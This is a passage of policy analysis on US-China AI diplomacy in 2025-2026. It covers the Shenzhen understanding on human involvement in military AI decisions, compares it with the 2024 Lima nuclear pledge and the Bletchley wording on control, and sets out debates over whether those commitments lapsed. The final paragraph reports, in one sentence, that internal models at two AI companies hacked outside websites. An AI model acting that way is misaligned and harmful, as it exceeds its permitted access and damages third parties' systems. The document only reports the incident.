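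### Bessent's speech of November 10

Bessent gave the fullest American description of the dialogue on November 10, at a New York dinner of the National Committee on US-China Relations, a private American group. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the coming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, which was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". He also expected risk management to become more necessary as the technology advanced.

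Bessent came closer to the Bletchley Declaration than any other official of the second Trump administration had when talking about China. He combined testing before release, which the American-led resolution had encouraged, with a general demand that people stay in charge. His phrase about human judgment covered more than weapons and is closer to Xi's sentence on human control than to the Lima statement. A negotiator could probably have combined Bessent's phrase and Xi's sentence easily into a joint one.

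Bessent described what he expected to discuss but made no promise on behalf of the United States. Exchanging best practices would not oblige either country to adopt them. But even a modest exchange would have been new, because Biden's officials had shared such work mainly with allies.

China's ambassador, Xie Feng, spoke at the same dinner. According to ifeng's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能* (2026), he called for cooperation in trade, technology and culture and for careful handling of differences. The Chinese-language report includes nothing from him on AI risks. It summarizes Bessent's plans as a channel for reporting risks and an exchange of testing standards, and omits his remark about human judgment. It puts the Chinese for "super intelligence" in quotation marks and otherwise uses "AI", so the new shared term had gained little use in six weeks.

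### Shenzhen, November 19

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, during a summit of Pacific economies. It was their third meeting of the year. That Monday, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centers abroad.

Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the Chinese account of the November meeting, contains one sentence on AI. Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more closely to guard against the technology's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". Xinhua reported no reply from Trump and quoted him only on the state of the relationship and on Taiwan. In September, the foreign ministry had attributed two sentences on AI to him. The Xinhua report does not mention military decisions,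 nuclear weapons or the Lima statement.

The main source on the American side is an interview Bessent gave CNBC on November 20, after returning from China. He said the presidents had agreed on the military use of AI, and he counted this among the trip's major achievements. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him as saying the leaders agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". Later in the interview he put it a third way, saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

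No known Chinese text confirms the understanding on military decisions, and the White House is not known to have issued a fact sheet on the Shenzhen meeting. The only known evidence for the understanding is therefore what one cabinet member said on television. More than a week later, Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

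There are still good reasons to believe Bessent. He followed the subject more closely than anyone else in the cabinet, and his early report of the incident line in September proved correct. It would also be surprising if Xi had refused the understanding, since he had asked for human control of all AI on the same day and China had accepted human responsibility for military AI in the 2023 REAIM call to action.

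But the White House had also announced an agreement on the term "super intelligence" that does not appear in Chinese documents. Bessent might have inferred a specific military understanding from Xi's general sentence, or from a conversation in which Xi did not object. Chinese diplomats did something similar after 2013, when they kept referring to American agreement on a "new model" of relations. Most likely, the presidents agreed on the point orally, with no text that officials on both sides had cleared. China's silence would then reveal little about its policy, but it would mean that Beijing had not formally agreed to any particular wording.

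News reports of a broader agreement are less reliable. BigGo Finance, a website that collects financial news, reported in *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) that the leaders had agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. Neither Xinhua nor Bessent, in the remarks Reuters reported, used that phrase. BigGo Finance also reported that Trump said the two had discussed superintelligence with great interest but without going into a definition. This is plausible and makes an agreement on detailed guardrails less likely. At the Shenzhen gathering, Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

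### Whether the November round took place

The next round of the dialogue was due in November, but there is no known public report that it took place. On November 24, five days after the presidents met, Abiri (2026) proposed in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, an article in the Chinese magazine Caixin, that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. The article's photo caption still described the next round as scheduled for November, but this is weak evidence that the round was still to come, because an editor may have copied the line from an older story.

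Officials may have met quietly, they may have counted their discussions in Shenzhen as the exchange, or the exchange may have been delayed. In September, Bessent had named Shenzhen as the place where senior officials would next discuss AI, and on November 10 he described the presidents' meeting there as a step in the dialogue. If officials met, they published nothing comparable to the September lists. The questions about the incident channel remained publicly unanswered.

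A missed date would be a worrying sign, though it would not mean that the dialogue had ended. The governments announced the dialogue only in September, and trade officials on both sides were busy with a tariff truce. But Biden and Xi's dialogue also stopped after one meeting. A change of administration explained much of that delay, whereas in late 2026 Trump and Xi were meeting every few weeks and had chosen the month themselves.

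### Lima and Shenzhen compared

The table shows how the understanding that Bessent described differs from the one Biden and Xi reached in Lima in November 2024.

| | Lima, November 2024 | Shenzhen, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | The decision to use nuclear weapons | "Major military actions"; in one sentence, "any military decisions" |
| What is required | That people keep "control" | That people are "involved" |
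| Nuclear weapons | Both governments named them | Bessent is not reported to have mentioned them |
| Form | Matching passages in two official readouts | Remarks in a television interview |
| Who announced it | Both governments | The US treasury secretary, a day later |
| Chinese text | Confirmed the same point | Only Xi's general sentence that AI must remain under human control |
| Earlier texts | The White House cited Geneva and the two UN resolutions | No known mention of Lima or any other earlier text |

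The Shenzhen understanding is wider in scope than the Lima statement. Lima covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, which no government has taken since 1945, whereas armed forces launch major operations fairly often. No shared text of 2023 or 2024 required a person to approve a conventional attack. Bessent's version would fill part of that gap if China confirmed it. How much it would fill depends on the meaning of "major", which Bessent did not define, and on which of his three sentences the governments adopted.

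The requirement itself is weaker because it calls for human involvement rather than human control. Control means that a person can refuse and has enough time and information to do so sensibly, whereas someone can be involved just by pressing a button when software recommends it. Bessent's last version also covers only the launch of an operation, so a general could comply by approving an attack in the morning, then leave drones to choose their own targets for the rest of the day.

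Using nuclear weapons would be a major military operation, so on any ordinary reading Bessent's words cover the case that Biden and Xi addressed. But they require only that people take some part in the decision, not that they control it. The two understandings do not conflict, because a government that keeps people in control also keeps them involved, so nothing said in Shenzhen releases either country from what it affirmed in Lima. The risk is that negotiators will start later drafts from the newer, weaker word because it is the one Trump's officials recognize.

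Lima is also stronger in form than Shenzhen, because each government published the same point in writing and either could hold the other to it. To complain of a breach of the Shenzhen understanding, China would have to quote an American interview, and the United States would have no Chinese words on military decisions to quote. By this measure, the September sentences on the dialogue and the channel are much better precedents than anything from Shenzhen, although they contain less.

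Neither government is known to have mentioned Lima in connection with Shenzhen. When Trump's officials repeated the hacking pledge in 2017, they dated it to 2015, but in 2026 they did not refer to a consensus of 2024. They had something to gain from the omission, because Bessent could hardly have presented the understanding as a major achievement of the trip while acknowledging that Biden had obtained a similar one two years before. China had its usual reasons for not bringing up a statement that limits its own nuclear forces.

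### Reaffirmation or a new start

The 2026 understandings continue some of the earlier commitments in substance, but officials on both sides presented them as new. The degree of continuity varies by commitment.

The administration has in effect partly reaffirmed the substance of the Lima statement on nuclear weapons. It says no major operation should begin without a human being, so it has not rejected the idea that people must decide on nuclear use. This makes it harder to argue that the Lima statement lapsed when Biden left office. But the administration has not renewed the Lima wording, and China has offered only Xi's sentence about AI in general, which it was already using before Lima and Bletchley.

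The dialogue revives the Geneva talks in the sense that the two governments have again accepted AI risk as a subject for official discussion. But they gave it a new name, new leaders and a new place among the trade negotiations. The White House wrote that the countries had "established" it, and the Chinese commerce ministry called the New York session the first of its kind. In practice it is a new start, and officials can join it without knowing what was said in Geneva. The incident channel is entirely new, because none of the texts the two countries shared in 2023 and 2024 provided for one.

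The Bletchley wording on control has gained the least support from the Trump–Xi understandings. Xi asked Trump twice in two months to help keep AI under human control, Bessent spoke of keeping human judgment in command, and Yuyuan Tantian called for a common definition of serious loss of control. The two governments have not turned these statements into wording they both endorse. In early December, the Bletchley Declaration was therefore still the only text in which the United States and China both acknowledged the risk that people might be unable to control advanced AI.

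Trump and Xi plan to meet for a fourth time at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Reuters expected them to settle the tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce there, and did not mention AI among the unresolved issues.

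## The arguments over whether the earlier texts still count

Few writers have asked directly whether the 2023 and 2024 texts survived the change of president. Most analysts debate whether the United States and China should make new promises on AI, and many never mention the old ones. Their work still suggests three positions: the texts no longer apply, they still apply, or governments promised so little in them that there was little to lose.

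### The case that the texts are dead

One argument is that a promise without legal force matters only to the extent that other governments believe its maker means to keep it, and that an administration can destroy that belief without withdrawing from anything. Trump's vice president mocked AI safety, his science adviser called existential risk an "ideological fixation", and his diplomats voted against a UN panel that the United States had agreed to in 2024. If so, a British or Japanese official would be foolish to rely on a 2023 declaration for American help with frontier risks.

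The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz came close to this position in February 2025, when he wrote in *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit* that the hope of coordination that began at Bletchley "seems to be dead". The American attitude troubled him more than the failure to agree on a statement. He wrote that the US delegation had demanded the removal of safety content from the Paris text and then refused to sign it anyway. No known official account confirms this. If it is true, the United States came closer to rejecting the Bletchley wording than its refusal to sign suggests. But Mowshowitz was writing about the whole effort at cooperation, and did not discuss whether the American endorsement of the Bletchley declaration had lapsed.

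The argument depends on the administration's 2025 views being settled. Wildeford doubted that they were in *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*, written within days of the summit. He was glad that the United States had not signed the Paris statement, because it left out the Bletchley passage on control. But he also wrote that sweeping changes in the consensus on AI "rarely last", and expected opinion in 2026 to be quite different. Events in 2026 proved him right, and they are the biggest problem for the argument. By the summer, the administration wanted to examine frontier models before their release. In November, according to AsiaOne, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI.

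Someone who thinks the texts no longer count could reply that Trump's officials returned to the subject but not to the texts. Trump himself called fears about AI a hoax the same month his officials negotiated the incident channel with China. American policy had therefore changed direction twice in less than two years, and could change again. That instability gives other governments good reason not to rely on the United States, but it doesn't show that the commitments have ended.

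The argument also overstates Washington's responsibility. Wildeford listed Israel, Saudi Arabia, Turkey and the Philippines among the Bletchley countries that had not signed in Paris either. *The Paris AI Summit*, from the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI, called the summit's statement a "welcome shift" away from discussion of AI safety focused on existential threats. The Bletchley Declaration had lost influence by then, partly because other governments and scholars also wanted to discuss other subjects.

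The argument that the earlier texts no longer count is weakest for the Lima statement, which says that people should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Nobody in the administration is known to have mocked that idea.

### The case that they still stand

Defenders of the texts can cite the State Department's view that a political commitment continues until a government withdraws from it. The Trump administration expressly withdrew from other commitments but not from these. In 2026 its officials repeated part of their substance, and negotiators can still use the agreed wording.

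The most prominent advocate of building on the earlier wording is Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Sullivan (2026) called for the two countries to "build on this foundation", meaning the Lima statement and the Geneva meeting, through regular talks between senior officials. In *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, Camp and Bachman (2025) had already suggested using the Lima pledge to start an official dialogue on military AI in general. They wrote from Sandia National Laboratories, which works for the US nuclear weapons agency, and published three months into Trump's term, when his administration had not said whether it would continue AI talks with China.

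Other analysts have treated the nuclear pledge as current. In June 2026, Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* described it as "the only concrete bilateral AI understanding to date". Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, argued that Biden's and Trump's AI policies had more in common than their rhetoric suggested. He considered frontier AI safety the one area of possible cooperation with China that carried over between the two administrations, and gave the pledge as his first example.

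These writers want to build on Lima. Sullivan and Werbach do not mention the Bletchley Declaration, so they support only a small part of the older texts. Some of these writers also misremember what the presidents said. Werbach wrote that Biden and Xi "signed an agreement", although they issued no joint document. Camp and Bachman described a promise not to give AI control of nuclear weapons systems, which is broader than a promise about the decision to use them. Chinese scholars have made similar mistakes. Agreed wording is valuable because it is exact, and it loses some of that value if specialists in both countries remember different versions.

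The case assumes that silence leaves a promise intact. That is probably correct, but an intact promise can still be useless. The biggest problem for this position is that people with good reason to quote the texts leave them out. In September 2026, the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* urged Trump and Xi to issue a joint statement on the risks of "misalignment and loss of control". The Bletchley passage on control covers both subjects. The center, a Washington think tank close to the Democrats, could have offered the passage to the White House as wording China had endorsed, but did not mention it.

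Singer (2026), of the Carnegie Endowment, also passed over the older texts in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*. He wanted talks in which both sides accept that the most extreme risks are real, which they had come close to doing on paper in 2023. He discussed the Geneva meeting, which he considered a failure, but not Bletchley or Lima. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a Stanford forum of specialists on the May summit, does not discuss Bletchley or Lima either. None of these authors addressed whether the earlier commitments had lapsed.

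The best reply is that agreed wording is useful to diplomats drafting a text, while analysts writing for the public have little need of it. Washington and Beijing have drafted very little about AI together since Trump returned, but the sentences they negotiated in September on the dialogue and the incident channel used none of the older language on control. A more ambitious text might use it, but there has been none so far.

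People who value the Lima statement disagree about how much anyone can build on it. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, Chris McGuire, who led policy on AI and China in Biden's National Security Council, called the nuclear pledge "sensible and important" but did not think it could serve as a template. The pledge did not limit China's development of AI, as harder agreements would. He also thought nuclear weapons were "likely a class of one", because neither country would willingly forgo the advantages of AI in any other military field.

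McGuire wrote this before the Beijing summit in May. The Shenzhen understanding, which by Bessent's account covers all major military operations, probably isn't the counterexample it appears to be, because a promise of human involvement, unlike one of human control, would require neither side to give up much. The weaker requirement may have allowed the presidents to extend the understanding beyond nuclear weapons.

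### The case that there was little to lose

The third and most dismissive position is that it hardly matters whether the promises survive. In most of their shared texts, the two governments promised only to cooperate, exchange experience and keep talking, so both could go on developing AI exactly as before. In November 2023, Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023) reported no sign that either government would accept a binding restriction on its freedom of action in AI, and the later texts contained no such restriction.

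The two governments also had different aims. According to Singer and McGuire, the American delegation in Geneva included technical experts who wanted to discuss extreme risks, while China sent diplomats who wanted the United States to lift its export controls. McGuire was responsible for the American policy at the time, so he is well informed but not impartial. The Asia Society analysis blames both sides, describing the Geneva channel as run by generalists who lacked the technical knowledge or authority to deal with frontier models. On either account, the two sides shared little purpose beyond holding the meeting.

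Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* came close to this position, arguing that the age of "polite summit declarations and non-binding commitments must end" and that governments needed meaningful agreements. Mowshowitz mourned the Bletchley process but called the declaration itself "the usual diplomatic drek". He expected the concrete legacy of the early summits to be the safety frameworks that AI companies had published. Those frameworks do not depend on whether the US government still stands by its endorsement of the declaration, so its change of policy did not cancel them.

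Sullivan's account of the Lima negotiations is the strongest evidence against this argument's premise that a text is worth only what it obliges governments to do. He admitted that the pledge might look like "diplomatic low-hanging fruit", since hardly any reasonable person wants AI to control nuclear weapons, but it took more than a year to negotiate. He wrote that Chinese officials are inherently skeptical of American proposals to reduce risk. Russia had also opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so China had to differ openly from Moscow to accept it. It is hard to see why the negotiations took so long if Beijing gave up nothing by agreeing.

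Sullivan has an obvious interest in making his own agreement sound hard to reach, and governments sometimes argue for years over symbols. A long negotiation suggests that a replacement would be hard to secure, though it does not prove that anyone's nuclear forces became safer. The difficulty of replacement applies mainly to the Lima agreement, because no known account describes a comparable dispute between Washington and Beijing over the word "control" at Bletchley.

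The point about separate motives is weaker, because governments join most agreements for reasons of their own. The Center for American Progress argued that talks on AI require mutual self-interest but not mutual trust. It reasoned that China's Communist Party would fear a rogue AI that caused chaos across the country, and would consider an American laboratory the most likely source. If this is right, Beijing has a reason to want American promises on control whoever is president. But if Chinese officials joined the talks mainly to get chips, they have less reason to care about the old commitments.

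### Whether American promises outlast a president

If American commitments on AI last for only one presidency, Beijing may discount new ones and offer little in return. Democratic Senator Edward Markey raised this problem on the day Biden and Xi met at Woodside in November 2023. The Washington Times (2023) quoted him as saying that nothing Xi told Biden was "binding on the next two presidents". Markey wanted a law to keep people in charge of nuclear launches whether or not the two leaders reached an agreement. The defense act Congress passed a year later gives Beijing more than Biden's word on this one point, but Beijing cannot learn from it whether Trump considers the understanding with Xi to be in force.

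After the Paris summit, Guiao asked in *Is the Paris AI Declaration as vulnerable as the climate accord?* whether the new volatility of the United States threatened cooperation on AI. The comparison with climate suggests that a treaty would not have solved the problem, because the Paris climate agreement is a treaty under international law and Trump has taken the United States out of it twice.

Beijing has reason to doubt US commitments even without a change of president. Paul Triolo, a contributor to the DigiChina forum, thought the May 2026 summit was mainly meant to reaffirm a pledge the two sides had made in Busan, South Korea, the previous October. Each had promised not to take steps that the other would see as a major escalation. Triolo wrote that the reaffirmation "did not appear to happen". Asked about extending the one-year trade truce, the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer,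 said only, "We'll see about that".

Commitments can be short-lived because of staff turnover as well as bad faith. The Asia Society analysis points out that American agencies change much of their leadership every four years. The Geneva channel disappeared along with the State Department position whose holder had helped to run it, and no agency with its own expertise and authority could continue the work. Turnover within a single term can have the same effect. In April 2026 the White House pushed out the new head of CAISI after four days because he had worked for Anthropic. Turnover explains the end of the Geneva talks better than a deliberate American decision to break a promise, and it is easier to remedy.

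No Chinese official is known to have made the credibility argument about the AI texts. China agreed to a new dialogue in 2026 although the previous one had stopped after a single meeting. Chinese officials may have discounted Biden's promises from the start, in which case Trump's neglect of those promises did little further damage to American credibility.

The main reply is that a promise is stronger when presidents of both parties have made it. Biden and Trump have now both told Xi, in different words, that people must have a part in the gravest military decisions. A later president who wanted to drop the idea would have to reject the position of a Republican as well as a Democrat. This has some support in Congress too. In May 2026 the Republican senator James Lankford told Semafor that he backed the administration's talks with China and wanted "some kind of international agreement" on the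 limits for AI.

This reply works only if the second promise is recognizably the same as the first. The Shenzhen understanding is weaker than the Lima statement and rests on Bessent's word alone. But Trump's officials reached a similar position without wanting to continue Biden's work, which may be better evidence of a lasting American interest than a polite reference to Lima would have been. The reply is fairly convincing about keeping decisions on nuclear weapons with humans, but not yet about the Bletchley passage on control, which only Biden's administration has endorsed together with China.

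### Americans who distrust any deal with Beijing

Some American skeptics worry more about whether Beijing keeps its promises than about whether Washington does. McGuire thought an agreement limiting China's AI would be impossible to verify and that China was "unlikely to abide by it". In his view, Beijing sees safety talks as a way to get technology and close the gap with the United States, which he put at eight months. He would permit a dialogue confined to safety, but only with much tighter export controls, so that China fell further behind and had more reason to bargain. He called China's record on arms control commitments poor but did not describe a particular breach, such as China's breach of its 2015 hacking pledge.

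Harding (2026) raised similar doubts in *Xi Comes to Washington*, a brief for the conservative Heritage Foundation, but did not discuss the earlier AI texts. He advised officials to remain skeptical of AI guardrails that nobody could enforce or verify. He wanted to judge the September summit by whether China had kept its promises from May, and pointed to slow soybean purchases and a troubled Boeing aircraft deal. His evidence is about trade, which may be a poor guide to how China would behave on nuclear weapons or AI.

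*AI Dialogue with China*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, recommended that the United States talk but sign nothing, citing two earlier treaties. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the great powers limited their battleships. Japan left the treaty system in 1934, after the others had spent years planning their navies around the limits. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention against biological weapons and then secretly built one of the largest programs in history to make them. The institute feared that AI would make it easy both to leave an agreement and to break it secretly, because AI has nothing as simple to count as naval tonnage.

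These are serious objections to a treaty that restricts AI development, but they apply much less to the texts of 2023 and 2024, in which neither country accepted a limit that the other could exploit by cheating. The R Street Institute itself saw value in voluntary norms and crisis channels. Cheating on the Lima pledge would be hard to detect, but it is hard to see what a leader would gain by letting a machine decide on nuclear war. The skeptics' doubts therefore matter mainly if negotiators try to make the older wording stricter.

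Advocates of talks reply that Chinese views of the risks have changed. Singer noted that Shanghai AI Lab had developed its own tests for extreme risks. Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, called the results similar to his company's. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society wrote in the DigiChina forum that Chinese officials were at first inclined to treat the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model as American hype, but later began to worry that American companies would have such tools while China's networks stayed exposed. Both examples make it more likely that Chinese officials want an agreement for reasons other than chips, though neither shows that Beijing would keep a promise that hurt its interests.

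The history McGuire cites suggests that a crisis might also change Beijing's mind. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on their first hotline in 1963, nine months after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and he thought China's leaders had no comparable experience. In July 2026, after he wrote, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that internal models had hacked outside websites. The Center for American Progress thought the shock had made leaders in both countries more willing to talk, and by the end of September the two governments had announced their incident channel. The July incidents were far less frightening than the Cuban crisis, and rivalry still limits what the two sides will do. Bessent, who led the American side of the talks, had ruled out a pause in AI development that same month "because the Chinese won't pause".
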